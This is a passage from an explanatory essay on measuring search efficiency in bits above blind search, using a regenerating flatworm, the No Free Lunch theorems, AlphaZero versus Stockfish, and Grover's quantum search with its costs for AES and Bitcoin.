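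One version of the measure also penalizes computing time on a logarithmic scale, so that a brute-force search over n bits is penalized about as much as storing n bits of the answer in the program. Each doubling of computing time counts as one bit, as in blind search, and Kosoy adopted this rate to penalize computation.

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) includes a successor called the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, and suggests interpreting its score as the number of bits in an agent's description that contribute to its agency. A commenter objected that some very agentic programs might score low, because explicit optimization algorithms are short. A program that checks every possible plan takes only a few lines, so it might score low too, as people who put brute force at zero may want. But an ingenious algorithm can be just as short, and a measure based only on length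 can't distinguish the two.

### The flatworm again

The choice of space and targets can also change published results. Chis-Ciure and Levin gave the flatworm that regrew a barium-tolerant head a K of 21, assuming that only one of 5.6 × 10^27 ten-gene combinations would work. If one in a billion worked instead, blind search would need about a billion tries. The worm's 100,000 stem cells, each trying one combination per 30-hour division, would need 10,000 rounds, or about 1.1 × 10^9 seconds (34 years). The worm took 37 days, so it was about 340 times faster than blind search, which gives a K of 2.5.

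| Share of combinations that work | Time for blind search (seconds) | K | Excess bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 5.6 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^27 | 21 | about 70 |
| One in 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 8.5 | 28 |
| One in 10^9 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 2.5 | 8 |
| One in 3 million | 3.2 × 10^6 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody has measured what share of ten-gene combinations work, but one in a billion is plausible. If tolerance needs changes in three particular genes and the other seven make no difference, about one combination in 27 million works, and K is about 1. If it needs changes in four particular genes, about one in 10 billion works, and K is about 3.6.

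The biological evidence is mixed on how many routes lead to barium tolerance. Chis-Ciure and Levin report that drugs which block calcium or chloride channels prevent barium from destroying the worm's head in the first place, so there may be several routes. They also report that inhibiting another channel, TRPM, abolishes the tolerance worms have acquired, so at least one component of the route they took seems indispensable. Measuring the share of possible gene changes that produce tolerance would require altering other sets of genes and seeing which worms survive barium with their heads intact.

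These assumptions decide which organism looks more intelligent. The amoeba that crawls towards food had a K of about 2.2, or 1.5 using a lower estimate of its speed. The worm scores far higher than the amoeba if only one combination works, about the same if one in a billion does, and lower if tolerance takes three particular genes. Critics of a single score can use this as a real example, at least until someone measures the share of combinations that work.

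Chis-Ciure and Levin anticipated the general problem, writing that specifying the blind walk is itself a problem of inference. Their example is a patch of cortex with 10,000 neurons and a million synapses. A random walk could range over synapse strengths, neuron firing rates or entire sequences of spikes, and each choice changes the number of states by orders of magnitude. They consider it a virtue of K that using it requires researchers to state such choices and makes their effect on the result explicit.

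The flatworm example supports them to some extent, since anyone can redo the calculation with a different share. But an assumption stated openly can still be wrong by 18 powers of ten. Estimates for two organisms that search the same space rest on the same assumptions, so much of the error cancels when someone compares them. None of it cancels in a comparison between an amoeba crossing a dish and a worm adjusting its genes, because they search different spaces.

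### Averaging over every problem

So far the problem has stayed fixed while the list of candidates changed. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready instead fixed the list and varied the problem. They considered a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible values. A problem is any assignment of one value to each candidate. A search algorithm is any rule for choosing a new candidate based on those already tried and their values. Because the rule never returns to an old candidate, the theorem counts only distinct evaluations.

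"No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization" proves that, averaged over all possible problems, all search algorithms that never test a candidate twice have the same chance of seeing any given sequence of values. Any measure of performance based on those values therefore has the same average for all of them. On average, a rule that climbs towards better values finds the best candidate no sooner than one that heads for worse values, or than blind search.

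An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box either contains a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Whichever box a searcher opens first holds a prize in four of them. If it is empty, four arrangements remain, and each of the other two boxes holds a prize in two of them. Opening the first box has therefore given the searcher no reason to prefer either of the others.

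*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) counts the problems that fit a searcher's observations. With n candidates, k possible values and m candidates already seen, k^(n−m) problems fit. For any unseen candidate, each value occurs in exactly k^(n−m−1) of them. If a searcher has seen four of ten candidates with values from 1 to 10, a million problems still fit, and each possible value of an unseen candidate occurs in 100,000 of them. TU Berlin's *No Free Lunch* lecture slides similarly say that every algorithm that doesn't repeat itself is equally blind to what it will see next.

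If all problems are equally likely, no searcher has more excess bits on average than exhaustive search, and every gain on some problems has a matching loss on the others. But the loss on each problem can be small. A searcher that gains 30 bits on one problem in a thousand can offset that by losing 0.03 bits on each of the rest.

Wolpert and Macready described performance as a match between an algorithm and a class of problems. An algorithm's overall chance of reaching a certain result is its chance on each possible problem, multiplied by the probability of meeting that problem and added up over all problems. This total is high only if the algorithm does well on the problems that are likely to occur. They cited the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Years of research on it have produced algorithms that match the cases researchers care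 about. Excess bits measure the same kind of match, so a score describes a searcher and a class of problems together.

Blind search can still serve as a zero point. In the same paper, Wolpert and Macready recommended random search as a benchmark that an algorithm should beat before anyone claims it suits a problem. They suggested recording how many evaluations the algorithm takes to find each new best value and how many random search would have needed. Comparing the two shows when the algorithm is entering an easier or harder part of the search.

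They also proved that, on any single fixed problem, the fraction of all possible deterministic algorithms that fail to reach a given value within n evaluations equals the chance that random search fails to reach it. An algorithm that does worse than the median run of random search has therefore done worse than at least half of all possible algorithms. In this sense, a blind searcher is average on every problem, and this result requires no assumption about which problems are common.

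### Which problems are likely

Several recent papers use the theorem to argue against the idea of general intelligence. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that no notion of general learning is independent of a distribution of tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that definitions of artificial general intelligence that claim true generality conflict with the theorem, because no single algorithm works best for every problem.

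The standard reply is that the world doesn't pose every problem equally often. *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, on the explanatory site Arbital, says that we live in a "low-entropy universe", far more ordered than one in which all the atoms have random positions. It adds that an argument ruling out machine intelligence in general would also rule out human brains, which do work. In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the idea of general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that the theorem does constrain any finite system, but that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

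Wolpert and Macready had already granted that no practitioner faces a uniform distribution of problems. But they argued that structure in the problems is no reason to choose a particular algorithm unless someone knows what the structure is and builds it into the algorithm. All algorithms again perform equally when averaged over all possible distributions of problems, instead of over problems. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, repeated that, loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, as many distributions favour the first as favour the second. An orderly world is therefore not enough to justify choosing one algorithm over another. A hill-climber needs a world in which good candidates tend to have good neighbours, and other equally orderly worlds would reliably lead it away from good candidates.

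That need not trouble anyone who has evidence about the world, because the theorem's exact condition is easy to break. Everitt and colleagues take this condition from earlier work by Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint. All algorithms are equal only if shuffling the values among the candidates never changes how likely a problem is. A smooth hill, for example, would have to be exactly as common as any one scramble of the same heights. Smooth hills are far more common than any one such scramble in engineering and biology, where small changes often have small effects.

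A general score based on this reply requires an assumption about how common each kind of problem is. Everitt and colleagues proposed weighting problems by the length of the shortest program that generates them, much as Kosoy proposed for actions. If all problems are weighted equally, nearly all the weight falls on problems with no pattern. For example, if a million candidates each pass or fail, fewer than one problem in a million has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the full list of results. Weighting by program length favours patterned problems without singling out one type of pattern. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) had already shown that a similar weighting lets some algorithms do better than others at classification.

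For search, Everitt and colleagues proved that some algorithms beat others under this weighting, but only to a limited extent. The limit comes from problems in which one candidate is worth 1 and all the rest are worth 0, like a needle in a haystack. These problems get substantial weight because they are simple to describe: stating the needle's position is enough. Yet every algorithm needs (N + 1)/2 evaluations on average to find a needle placed at random among N candidates. The average search time over all problems therefore grows in proportion to N for any algorithm, and no algorithm beats blind search by more than a constant factor. Everitt and colleagues warn against making too much of this, because the constant may be enormous, on the order of 2^100 for an algorithm with a 100-bit description.

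The result also depends on averaging search times, which a few very long searches dominate. Suppose every problem has 2^40 candidates. Half the problems are needles, on which a searcher does no better than blind search, and on the other half it goes straight to the answer. Its average time is about half that of blind search, a gain of one bit. But its excess bits are about 0 on the needles and 40 on the rest, an average of 20. Anyone who offers a general score has to say which problems it covers, how they are weighted, and whether it averages times or bits.

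## What counts as a unit of effort: AlphaZero and Stockfish

After choosing a space of candidates and a class of problems, we still have to decide what to count as effort. Counting evaluations works for a safe or a cipher, where each try takes about the same amount of work whoever makes it, but chess programs evaluate positions in very different ways. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a free program then among the strongest in the world, while examining about a thousandth as many positions. But it did far more arithmetic on each one, so which program searched more efficiently depends on whether we count positions or arithmetic operations.

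### A thousandth of the positions

Both programs look ahead from the current position and estimate how good the resulting positions are. The Stockfish of that time estimated this with formulas that chess players and programmers had refined by hand. AlphaZero used a neural network that had learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. The program then simulates many continuations. It favours moves with high probabilities and good predicted results, as well as moves it has rarely tried.

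*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reports a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, with three hours per side and 15 extra seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It searched about 60,000 positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish. In further matches where Stockfish kept its full time, AlphaZero still won with a tenth of that time, searching about 1/10,000 as many positions. It fell behind with a thirtieth of the time, as McGourty (2018) noted in *AlphaZero really is that good*.

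These handicap matches make the conversion to bits simple. Two searchers that reach the same result have the same optimization power, so when we subtract one score from the other, that term cancels:

difference in excess bits = log2(Stockfish's effort / AlphaZero's effort).

Given equal time, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish while examining a thousandth as many positions, so it was ahead by at least 10 bits. The two were equally strong when AlphaZero had somewhere between a tenth and a thirtieth of Stockfish's time, and so examined between 1/10,000 and 1/30,000 as many positions. Its lead was therefore between 13.3 and 14.9 bits. This comparison doesn't require choosing the space of chess policies that a blind searcher would draw from.

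The figure for shogi, or Japanese chess, is similar. The champion program Elmo searched 25 million positions per second. AlphaZero won 46% of the games with a hundredth of Elmo's time, searching about 1/40,000 as many positions. That ratio is equivalent to 15.3 bits, though AlphaZero was slightly weaker than Elmo under these conditions.

People search far less than either program. The companion article *AlphaZero* (2018) estimates that a human grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and the best conventional engines tens of millions. The figures for the programs correspond to about one second of thinking. In the match, AlphaZero spent a twentieth of its remaining time on each move, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero* page, so it spent about nine minutes on its first move and searched about 32 million positions.

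IBM's Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions per second when it played Garry Kasparov in 1997, according to its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, or more than 20 billion in a typical three-minute move. Deep Blue won by only 3.5 points to 2.5, so they were close in strength. If Kasparov considered a few hundred positions per move, he was ahead by about 26 bits, counting positions. But nobody knows how much work a grandmaster's brain does on each position, and the same question arises for AlphaZero's network.

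A count of positions searched leaves out some effort. In the first match, which DeepMind announced in 2017, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Critics complained that Stockfish had too little memory for storing search results, and that a fixed minute per move stopped it from managing its own time. For the 2018 match, DeepMind gave Stockfish 32 gigabytes of memory, the settings from a computer chess championship and control of its own clock. In another match, Stockfish could also use an opening book, a store of good opening moves that people and programs had worked out beforehand. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reported that Stockfish then won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero had the black pieces, though not the match. Looking up a book move takes almost no search during the game, because the search took place earlier.

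### Counting operations

We can estimate how much arithmetic each program did per position from published figures.

AlphaZero's network passes the 8 × 8 board through 19 blocks of two layers each. Each layer computes 256 new numbers for every square, using 256 numbers from each of the nine squares in a 3 × 3 neighbourhood to compute each one. One layer takes 64 × 256 × 256 × 9, or about 38 million, multiplications, each followed by an addition. The 38 layers, together with smaller ones for input and output, take about 1.5 billion multiplications and as many additions, or 3 billion operations per position. At 60,000 positions per second, the network performs about 180 trillion operations per second.

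The hardware could do this much computation. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), which are chips for neural networks, plus 44 ordinary processor cores. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) gives each chip's maximum speed as 92 trillion operations per second, so the estimate is about half of what four chips could do.

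Stockfish ran on 44 cores at 2.2 billion cycles per second each, or about 1,600 cycles per position. *Batch Size Influence on Performance of Graphic and Tensor Processing Units* (2018) rates an ordinary processor at roughly one instruction per cycle, or ten with vector extensions, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once. At those rates, Stockfish used between 1,600 and 16,000 operations per position, and AlphaZero used between 190,000 and 1.9 million times as many.

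AlphaZero's thousandfold saving in positions is too small to offset the larger number of operations it did on each one. It did between 190 and 1,900 times as many operations per second as Stockfish. The two were equally strong when AlphaZero had a tenth to a thirtieth of Stockfish's time, and it still did between 6 and 190 times as many operations. Stockfish was therefore ahead by 2.6 to 7.5 bits when effort is counted in operations.

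An operation isn't a uniform unit either. The TPU multiplies 8-bit integers, while Stockfish's processors work on numbers of up to 64 bits. Jouppi and colleagues cite an estimate that an 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one. If one of Stockfish's operations counted as ten of AlphaZero's, AlphaZero's lead in operations would disappear under the lower estimate but not under the higher one.

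### Counting energy

Measuring effort in energy avoids having to weigh one kind of operation against another. Jouppi and colleagues found that a server with two 18-core processors, similar to Stockfish's machine, drew 455 watts when busy and had a rated power of 504 watts. A server with four TPUs drew 384 watts when busy and had a rated power of 861 watts. AlphaZero's machine also had to run the tree search on its ordinary cores, so it may have drawn more than 384 watts when busy. On these figures, AlphaZero used between 0.84 times (busy) and 1.7 times (rated) as much power as Stockfish. At equal strength, it therefore used between a thirty-sixth and a sixth of the energy.

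| Unit of effort | AlphaZero's use per second (Stockfish = 1) | AlphaZero's use at equal strength (Stockfish = 1) | AlphaZero's lead in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 1/1,000 | 1/30,000 to 1/10,000 | 13.3 to 14.9 |
| Time, each on its own hardware | 1 | 1/30 to 1/10 | 3.3 to 4.9 |
| Energy | 0.84 to 1.7 | 1/36 to 1/6 | 2.6 to 5.2 |
| Arithmetic operations | 190 to 1,900 | 6 to 190 | −7.5 to −2.6 |

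AlphaZero still has an advantage when effort is measured in energy, but it is about ten bits smaller. Much of the rest comes from its TPUs. The two-processor server can do at most 5.2 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Scaled up to 44 cores, that rate would let AlphaZero's network evaluate about 2,000 positions per second, a thirtieth of its speed in the match. Stockfish came out ahead when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of the time, and programs rarely reach a processor's peak speed. Stockfish would therefore probably have won if both programs had run on identical processors without TPUs.

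Silver and colleagues answer that each program ran on the hardware its designers built it for, and that Stockfish can't use a TPU. That makes the match a fair contest between two whole systems, but less suitable for comparing two search methods, because Google's engineers had designed a chip that does neural-network arithmetic very efficiently and nobody had designed one for Stockfish. None of these figures include AlphaZero's training, which used 5,000 TPUs for nine hours, as much work as its four-chip match machine could do in about 15 months.

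### Who pays for the evaluation

A codebreaker tests a key by running the cipher, which is set by the problem and is the same for everyone. Running it more cleverly can't reveal which key to try next. Outside simple endgames, a chess program has no such test, so it has to make its own estimate of a position's value, and better estimates are one of the main ways one program can surpass another. A count of positions counts every estimate as the same amount of effort, however much work went into it.

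A program can therefore reduce its count by moving work from the search into the evaluation. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's assessment of every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. The network scores each legal move once, and the program plays the highest-scoring one without looking further ahead. The program reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people.

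A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so this program makes about 35 evaluations per move. It evaluates far fewer positions than AlphaZero did at the same level of play. But each evaluation takes tens of billions of operations, and the training data came from billions of short searches by Stockfish.

Counting positions is still useful because it describes the program without its hardware. AlphaZero would examine the same positions and choose the same move on a slower computer if it had enough time. The count also captures Newell and Simon's idea that intelligence averts the explosion of search. Silver and colleagues suggested that the network may make up for the smaller number of evaluations by concentrating on the most promising lines, and a factor of 10,000 or more in positions measures that selectivity quite well. It does not measure how much computation the selectivity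 requires, which has to be counted in operations or energy.

People who reject a single score were looking for two real searchers whose ranking depends on which reasonable unit of effort is used. AlphaZero and Stockfish are a good example, at least if an operation counts the same on both kinds of chip. Defenders of the brute-force baseline can reply that they would use one unit throughout. If they choose operations, as cryptographers do when they estimate the work needed to find an AES key, they have to accept that the 2018 Stockfish searched more efficiently than AlphaZero, even though AlphaZero beat it.

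### How far Stockfish is above brute force

Stockfish is far from a brute-force searcher, though reports of the match can give the opposite impression because they often contrasted AlphaZero's selective search with the huge number of positions Stockfish examined. Even the oldest and simplest form of Stockfish's search method skips nearly everything that full enumeration would examine.

The method is alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees at least a draw. It then considers a second move and finds that the opponent has a reply that wins a rook and the game. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because this reply already makes the second move worse than the first.

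How much this saves depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it always starts with the best move, then in the lines it rejects it considers every move by one player but only one reply by the other, so the number of positions is multiplied by the number of legal moves only at every second step. If each position has b legal moves and the program searches d moves ahead, counting both players' moves, full enumeration reaches b^d final positions. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed in 1975 that alpha-beta with perfect ordering examines about b^(d/2) of them, or exactly 2b^(d/2) − 1 when d is even. With the worst possible ordering, it examines all b^d. In both cases it arrives at the same value for the position as full enumeration.

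For chess, with b at about 35, looking 12 moves ahead (six by each player) gives 3.4 × 10^18 final positions. Alpha-beta with perfect ordering needs to examine 3.7 billion of them. At 60 million positions per second, the full search would take about 1,800 years and alpha-beta about one minute, a difference of 30 bits. This is twice the gap between AlphaZero and Stockfish in positions. The difference also grows with depth, since alpha-beta gains two bits for each doubling of effort, as Grover's algorithm does.

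No program has perfect ordering, because that would require identifying the best moves before searching for them. Engines come close by first trying captures and moves that did well in a shallower search. Stockfish also cuts short lines that look unpromising, which risks missing a good move but lets it search much further than 12 moves ahead in a minute.

Even the full enumeration in this comparison uses some chess knowledge, because it judges the final positions with a chess evaluation. A searcher that knew only the rules would have to follow every line to the end of the game. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10^120 possible games, which would make such a search a task of about 400 bits. Measured against that search, AlphaZero and Stockfish are probably both hundreds of bits above zero, and the disagreement over units concerns at most 15 of those bits. Nobody can give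 either program's exact score, because nobody knows how close they come to perfect play.

### Chess engines since 2018

The contrast between a fast program with simple formulas and a slow one with a neural network didn't last. In 2020 Stockfish adopted a small neural network designed for ordinary processors. A move changes the contents of only a few squares, so the program can update the network's first layer from the previous position instead of recomputing it. Version 16.1 removed the handcrafted evaluation entirely, according to Stockfish's release notes.

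Stockfish is still fast with the network. Its developers announced that version 18, from 2026, can search more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. On a machine with 256 cores, that would be 1,200 to 1,600 cycles per position, about what the handcrafted version needed in 2018.

Stockfish gets some of its chess knowledge from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's principles. Stockfish's developers trained version 18's networks on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. For version 19 they used hundreds of billions of positions and had a strong Leela network rescore all of them. Stockfish's ability to choose a move with little computing therefore depends on a great deal of earlier computing by a program whose evaluation requires much more of it. A count of effort during play leaves out that earlier computing, as it left out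 AlphaZero's training.

Stockfish and Leela have met in many finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish won their 2025 final by 57.5 points to 42.5. Leela did not reach the 2026 final, in which Stockfish beat a newcomer called Reckless by 59 to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The gap between Stockfish and Leela may be smaller than these results suggest, because a forum user in Blass's thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) noted that Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in the preceding division, though over only a few games.

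The organisers gave the programs different machines. According to Chessdom's *Innovations in Top Chess Engine Championship Season 28* (2025), Stockfish has had 256 processor cores since 2025, and Leela has had eight graphics cards that together draw about 3,600 watts. In the forum thread *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Schröder (2026) asked whether 512 processor threads against eight graphics cards was fair. Someone replied that the eight cards contain 174,080 cores, so by that count Leela had the advantage. Schröder answered that the two kinds of core aren't comparable. Another participant compared rated power, 720 watts for Stockfish's processors and 4,600 for Leela's cards, and concluded that no measure he could think of favoured Stockfish.

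On either figure for the cards, Leela had at least five times as much power as Stockfish and still lost the 2025 final. The 2018 ranking by energy has therefore reversed, and Stockfish, with its faster evaluation, now gets the better result with less energy. Hardware can't explain the change, because Leela fell from first place to fifth in the rapid event at Chess.com's computer championship, where the machines had stayed the same for years. Leela may still be the more selective searcher if we count positions instead of energy.

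### What a doubling of search is worth

Chess players measure strength in Elo points, which predict results. Equal ratings mean an expected score of 50%, and a 52-point lead means about 57.4%. AlphaZero scored 574.5 out of 1,000, so it was about 52 points stronger than Stockfish. (*Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* (Albert Silver, 2018) gives 104, which is close to the figure for the 2017 match.) AlphaZero lost that 52-point lead when its time was cut to between a tenth and a thirtieth, or by 3.3 to 4.9 halvings. Each halving therefore reduced its lead by 11 to 16 points on average.

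The gain can be much smaller for today's best engines. In the thread *Lzero is number 5. engine?*, forum user Uski estimated the difference between 128 and 256 cores at only 1 or 2 points. Doubling the cores doesn't quite double the useful search, because parallel cores repeat some of each other's work. Strong programs also draw most games that start from balanced positions, which leaves little room for extra search to improve the score.

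This makes it risky to convert playing strength into bits. Suppose a new version of an engine is 30 points stronger than the old one. If a doubling of search is worth 15 points, the improvement equals two doublings, or 2 bits. If a doubling is worth 1.5 points, the same improvement equals 20 bits. If the old version no longer gains from more search, no amount of it would match the new version.

The alternative is to fix the quality of play at a level both versions can reach and compare their effort, as the handicap matches did. The Stockfish developers made such a comparison when they announced version 17, which they said analyses games at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality. That is a gain of at least 2.6 bits, measured in time on the user's own computer.

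## Which physics the baseline assumes: Grover's algorithm

AlphaZero and Stockfish both ran on classical computers, on which blind search gains one bit each time its effort doubles. On a quantum computer, blind search can gain two bits per doubling by using Grover's algorithm, which uses no information about the problem except the results of its queries. Grover (1996), in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, gave the example of finding a phone number in a directory that lists N names in random order. A classical computer has to read N/2 names for an even chance of finding the right one, but a quantum computer needs a number of steps proportional to √N. For a million names, about 785 queries will almost certainly find the right one.

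### How the algorithm works

A quantum computer can hold all N candidates in a superposition, a state that gives each candidate a number called its amplitude. Measuring the computer yields a single candidate, and the probability of getting each one is the square of its amplitude. One query can act on every amplitude at once, but measuring straight after the query still gives a random candidate. Because amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative, later steps can make them cancel for the wrong candidates and build up for the right one.

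With one target among N candidates, the algorithm goes as follows.

1. Give every candidate the same amplitude, 1/√N, so that the squares add up to 1.
2. Make one query, which flips the sign of the target's amplitude. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, because squaring removes the sign.
3. Reflect every amplitude about the mean of them all, so that an amplitude a becomes 2 × mean − a.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run about (π/4)√N times in all, then measure.

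When N is large, the mean amplitude in the first round is close to 1/√N, so the reflection hardly changes the amplitudes of the wrong candidates. It raises the target's amplitude from −1/√N to about 3/√N. Each of the next rounds adds roughly another 2/√N.

With four candidates, one query is enough. The table follows the amplitudes when C is the target.

| Stage | A | B | C (target) | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
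| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First query | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| First reflection | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second query | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second reflection | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

After the first reflection, a measurement always gives C. Someone who tries the four candidates one at a time needs 2.5 tries on average. But a second round returns the probability of each candidate to 1/4.

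A picture of a rotating arrow explains the overshoot. The wrong candidates always share the same amplitude, so two numbers describe the whole state, and we can draw it as an arrow of length 1 whose height is the target's amplitude. The arrow starts at a small angle θ above the horizontal, with sin θ = 1/√N, and each round turns it by 2θ. After T rounds,

probability of finding the target = sin²((2T + 1)θ).

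With four candidates, θ is 30°, so the arrow moves from 30° to 90° and then to 150°. With many candidates, θ is close to 1/√N radians, and the arrow takes about (π/4)√N rounds to point straight up. The last few rounds add little to the chance of success. Zalka calculated in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* (1999) that stopping earlier, and starting again after a failure, reduces the average number of queries by about 12%.

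### Two bits for each doubling

If a share p of the candidates are good enough, the algorithm needs about (π/4)/√p queries. For a k-bit target, p is 1/2^k. Solving for k gives

bits reached with n queries = 2 log2 n + 0.7.

A 40-bit target therefore takes about 824,000 queries, while classical blind search needs about 1.1 trillion on average. Subtracting the classical baseline of 19.7 bits leaves 20.3 excess bits, although the searcher knew nothing about the target. The excess rises to about 30 bits for a 60-bit target and about 40 for an 80-bit one. The classical baseline was meant to stop a blind searcher from raising its score just by running longer, but a blind searcher using Grover's algorithm can still do so.

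Grover's algorithm also beats classical search when it is stopped early. After 1,024 queries, the quantum searcher has about four chances in a million of finding the 40-bit target, while a classical searcher has about one in a billion. The ratio is about 4,100, or 12 bits.

### Why no blind search does better

Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (1997) that a quantum search with no information about the structure of the problem needs at least on the order of √N queries. According to *An information-theoretic analysis of Grover's algorithm*, their work came before Grover's algorithm, which reaches this limit.

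The argument compares two runs of the same search, one with a target and one without. The search can identify the target only if the two runs end in clearly different states. A query can separate them only through the amplitude on the target. Since the squares of all N amplitudes add up to 1 and the search has no information about which candidate to favour, that amplitude is typically no more than 1/√N. A query flips the sign of this amplitude, which changes it by twice its size, so T queries can separate the runs by at most about 2T/√N. Certain success requires a separation of about √2, which gives T ≥ √(N/2), or about 0.71√N.

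Grover's algorithm uses 0.785√N queries, 11% more than this bound. Zalka showed that the bound was slightly too low, because the states move along an arc, so the separations from successive queries don't add up in a straight line. He proved that no quantum algorithm has a higher chance of success than Grover's for any number of queries up to about (π/4)√N. Blind search can therefore gain at most two bits per doubling under quantum mechanics.

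### Time and machines no longer trade evenly

Classical blind search can trade time for machines one for one, but quantum search can't. Suppose that S quantum computers each search their own share of the list. Each has N/S candidates and needs (π/4)√(N/S) queries, so a hundred machines make the search only ten times faster. If each machine makes T queries in sequence,

bits reached = 2 log2 T + log2 S + 0.7.

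Doubling the time adds two bits, twice as many as doubling the number of machines. Zalka proved that S machines can't cut the time by more than a factor of √S, even if they share entangled quantum states. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) describes a hybrid scheme that does better than simply dividing the list, but the improvement is too small to change how the time depends on S.

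With 1,024 machines, the 40-bit search takes each machine about 26,000 queries, 1/32 of the time one machine would take. The total rises from 824,000 queries to 26 million, and the excess over the classical baseline falls from 20.3 bits to 15.3. A quantum baseline therefore has to specify both the total number of queries and how many run at the same time.

### Finding the best candidate without a pass mark

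Grover's algorithm needs a test that separates targets from everything else, and best-of-n has no such test. Dürr and Høyer solved this in *A quantum algorithm for finding the minimum* (1996) with a moving threshold. Their algorithm picks a random candidate as the threshold, uses quantum search to find a better one, makes that the new threshold, and repeats. The number of better candidates is unknown at each stage, so they used a version of quantum search that doesn't require that number.

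Each new threshold leaves about half as many better candidates on average, so each search takes about √2 times as long as the one before. The last few searches take most of the time, and the total stays proportional to √N. *Robust quantum minimum finding with an application to hypothesis selection* (2020) gives the guarantee as 22.5√N + 1.4 log²N steps for an even chance of finding the best candidate. For 2^40 candidates, that is about 24 million steps, compared with 550 billion classical evaluations for the same chance. Like a search with a known target, quantum best-of-n therefore gains two bits each time n doubles, but on these figures it reaches about 2 log2 n − 9 bits, nearly ten fewer.

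### Searching for an AES key

No known attack on the full AES-128 cipher does much better than trying all 2^128 keys. Grover's algorithm would need about 2^64 queries, but they must run one after another. For this reason, Valsorda calls it a common misconception that quantum computers halve the security of a key. He assumes that a gate, the basic operation of a quantum computer, takes a microsecond, and that checking one key takes 232 gates in sequence. On those figures, a single machine would need more than 100 million years.

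An attacker who wanted the key within ten years would need about 140 trillion (2^47) machines, each with 724 logical qubits, which are units of quantum memory protected against errors. Together, the machines would search only about 12 million times faster than one machine.

NIST allows for this by limiting the number of gates a quantum attack can run in sequence, which it calls MAXDEPTH. Its lowest limit, 2^40, is roughly the number that currently planned quantum computers could run in a year. A limit of 2^64 corresponds to what classical computers could run in a decade, and 2^96 to what atom-sized qubits with signals at the speed of light could run in a millennium. NIST estimates that finding an AES-128 key takes 2^170/MAXDEPTH quantum gates, compared with 2^143 classical ones. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 2^157/MAXDEPTH,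 and notes that at a limit of 2^96 the attacker wouldn't need to divide the search.

NIST also warns that a quantum gate could cost billions or trillions of times as much as a classical one. That factor is 30 to 40 bits, and subtracting it gives the last column below.

| Gates in sequence | Estimate | Quantum gates needed | Bits saved, all gates equal | Bits saved after gate costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
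| 2^40 | NIST | 2^130 | 13 | −27 to −17 |
| 2^40 | Later | 2^117 | 26 | −14 to −4 |
| 2^64 | NIST | 2^106 | 37 | −3 to 7 |
| 2^64 | Later | 2^93 | 50 | 10 to 20 |

On either estimate, quantum blind search does worse than classical blind search in runs of about a year. It can do better only if the machines run far longer or quantum gates come to need far fewer resources. NIST advises designers of highly secure systems to consider that the gap in resources needed between quantum and classical gates might narrow greatly or disappear.

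Bitcoin mining is a blind search with a much shorter deadline. Miners try block headers until one has a hash below a target, and someone succeeds about every ten minutes. Dallaire-Demers (2026), in *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining*, estimated what Grover's algorithm would require at the difficulty of January 2025, when a hit was worth about 79 bits. The answer was about 10^23 physical qubits and 10^25 watts, a few per cent of the Sun's output. The existing network uses 15 gigawatts. (BTQ Technologies, a company whose team shares the authorship, funded the study.)

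### The cost of correcting errors

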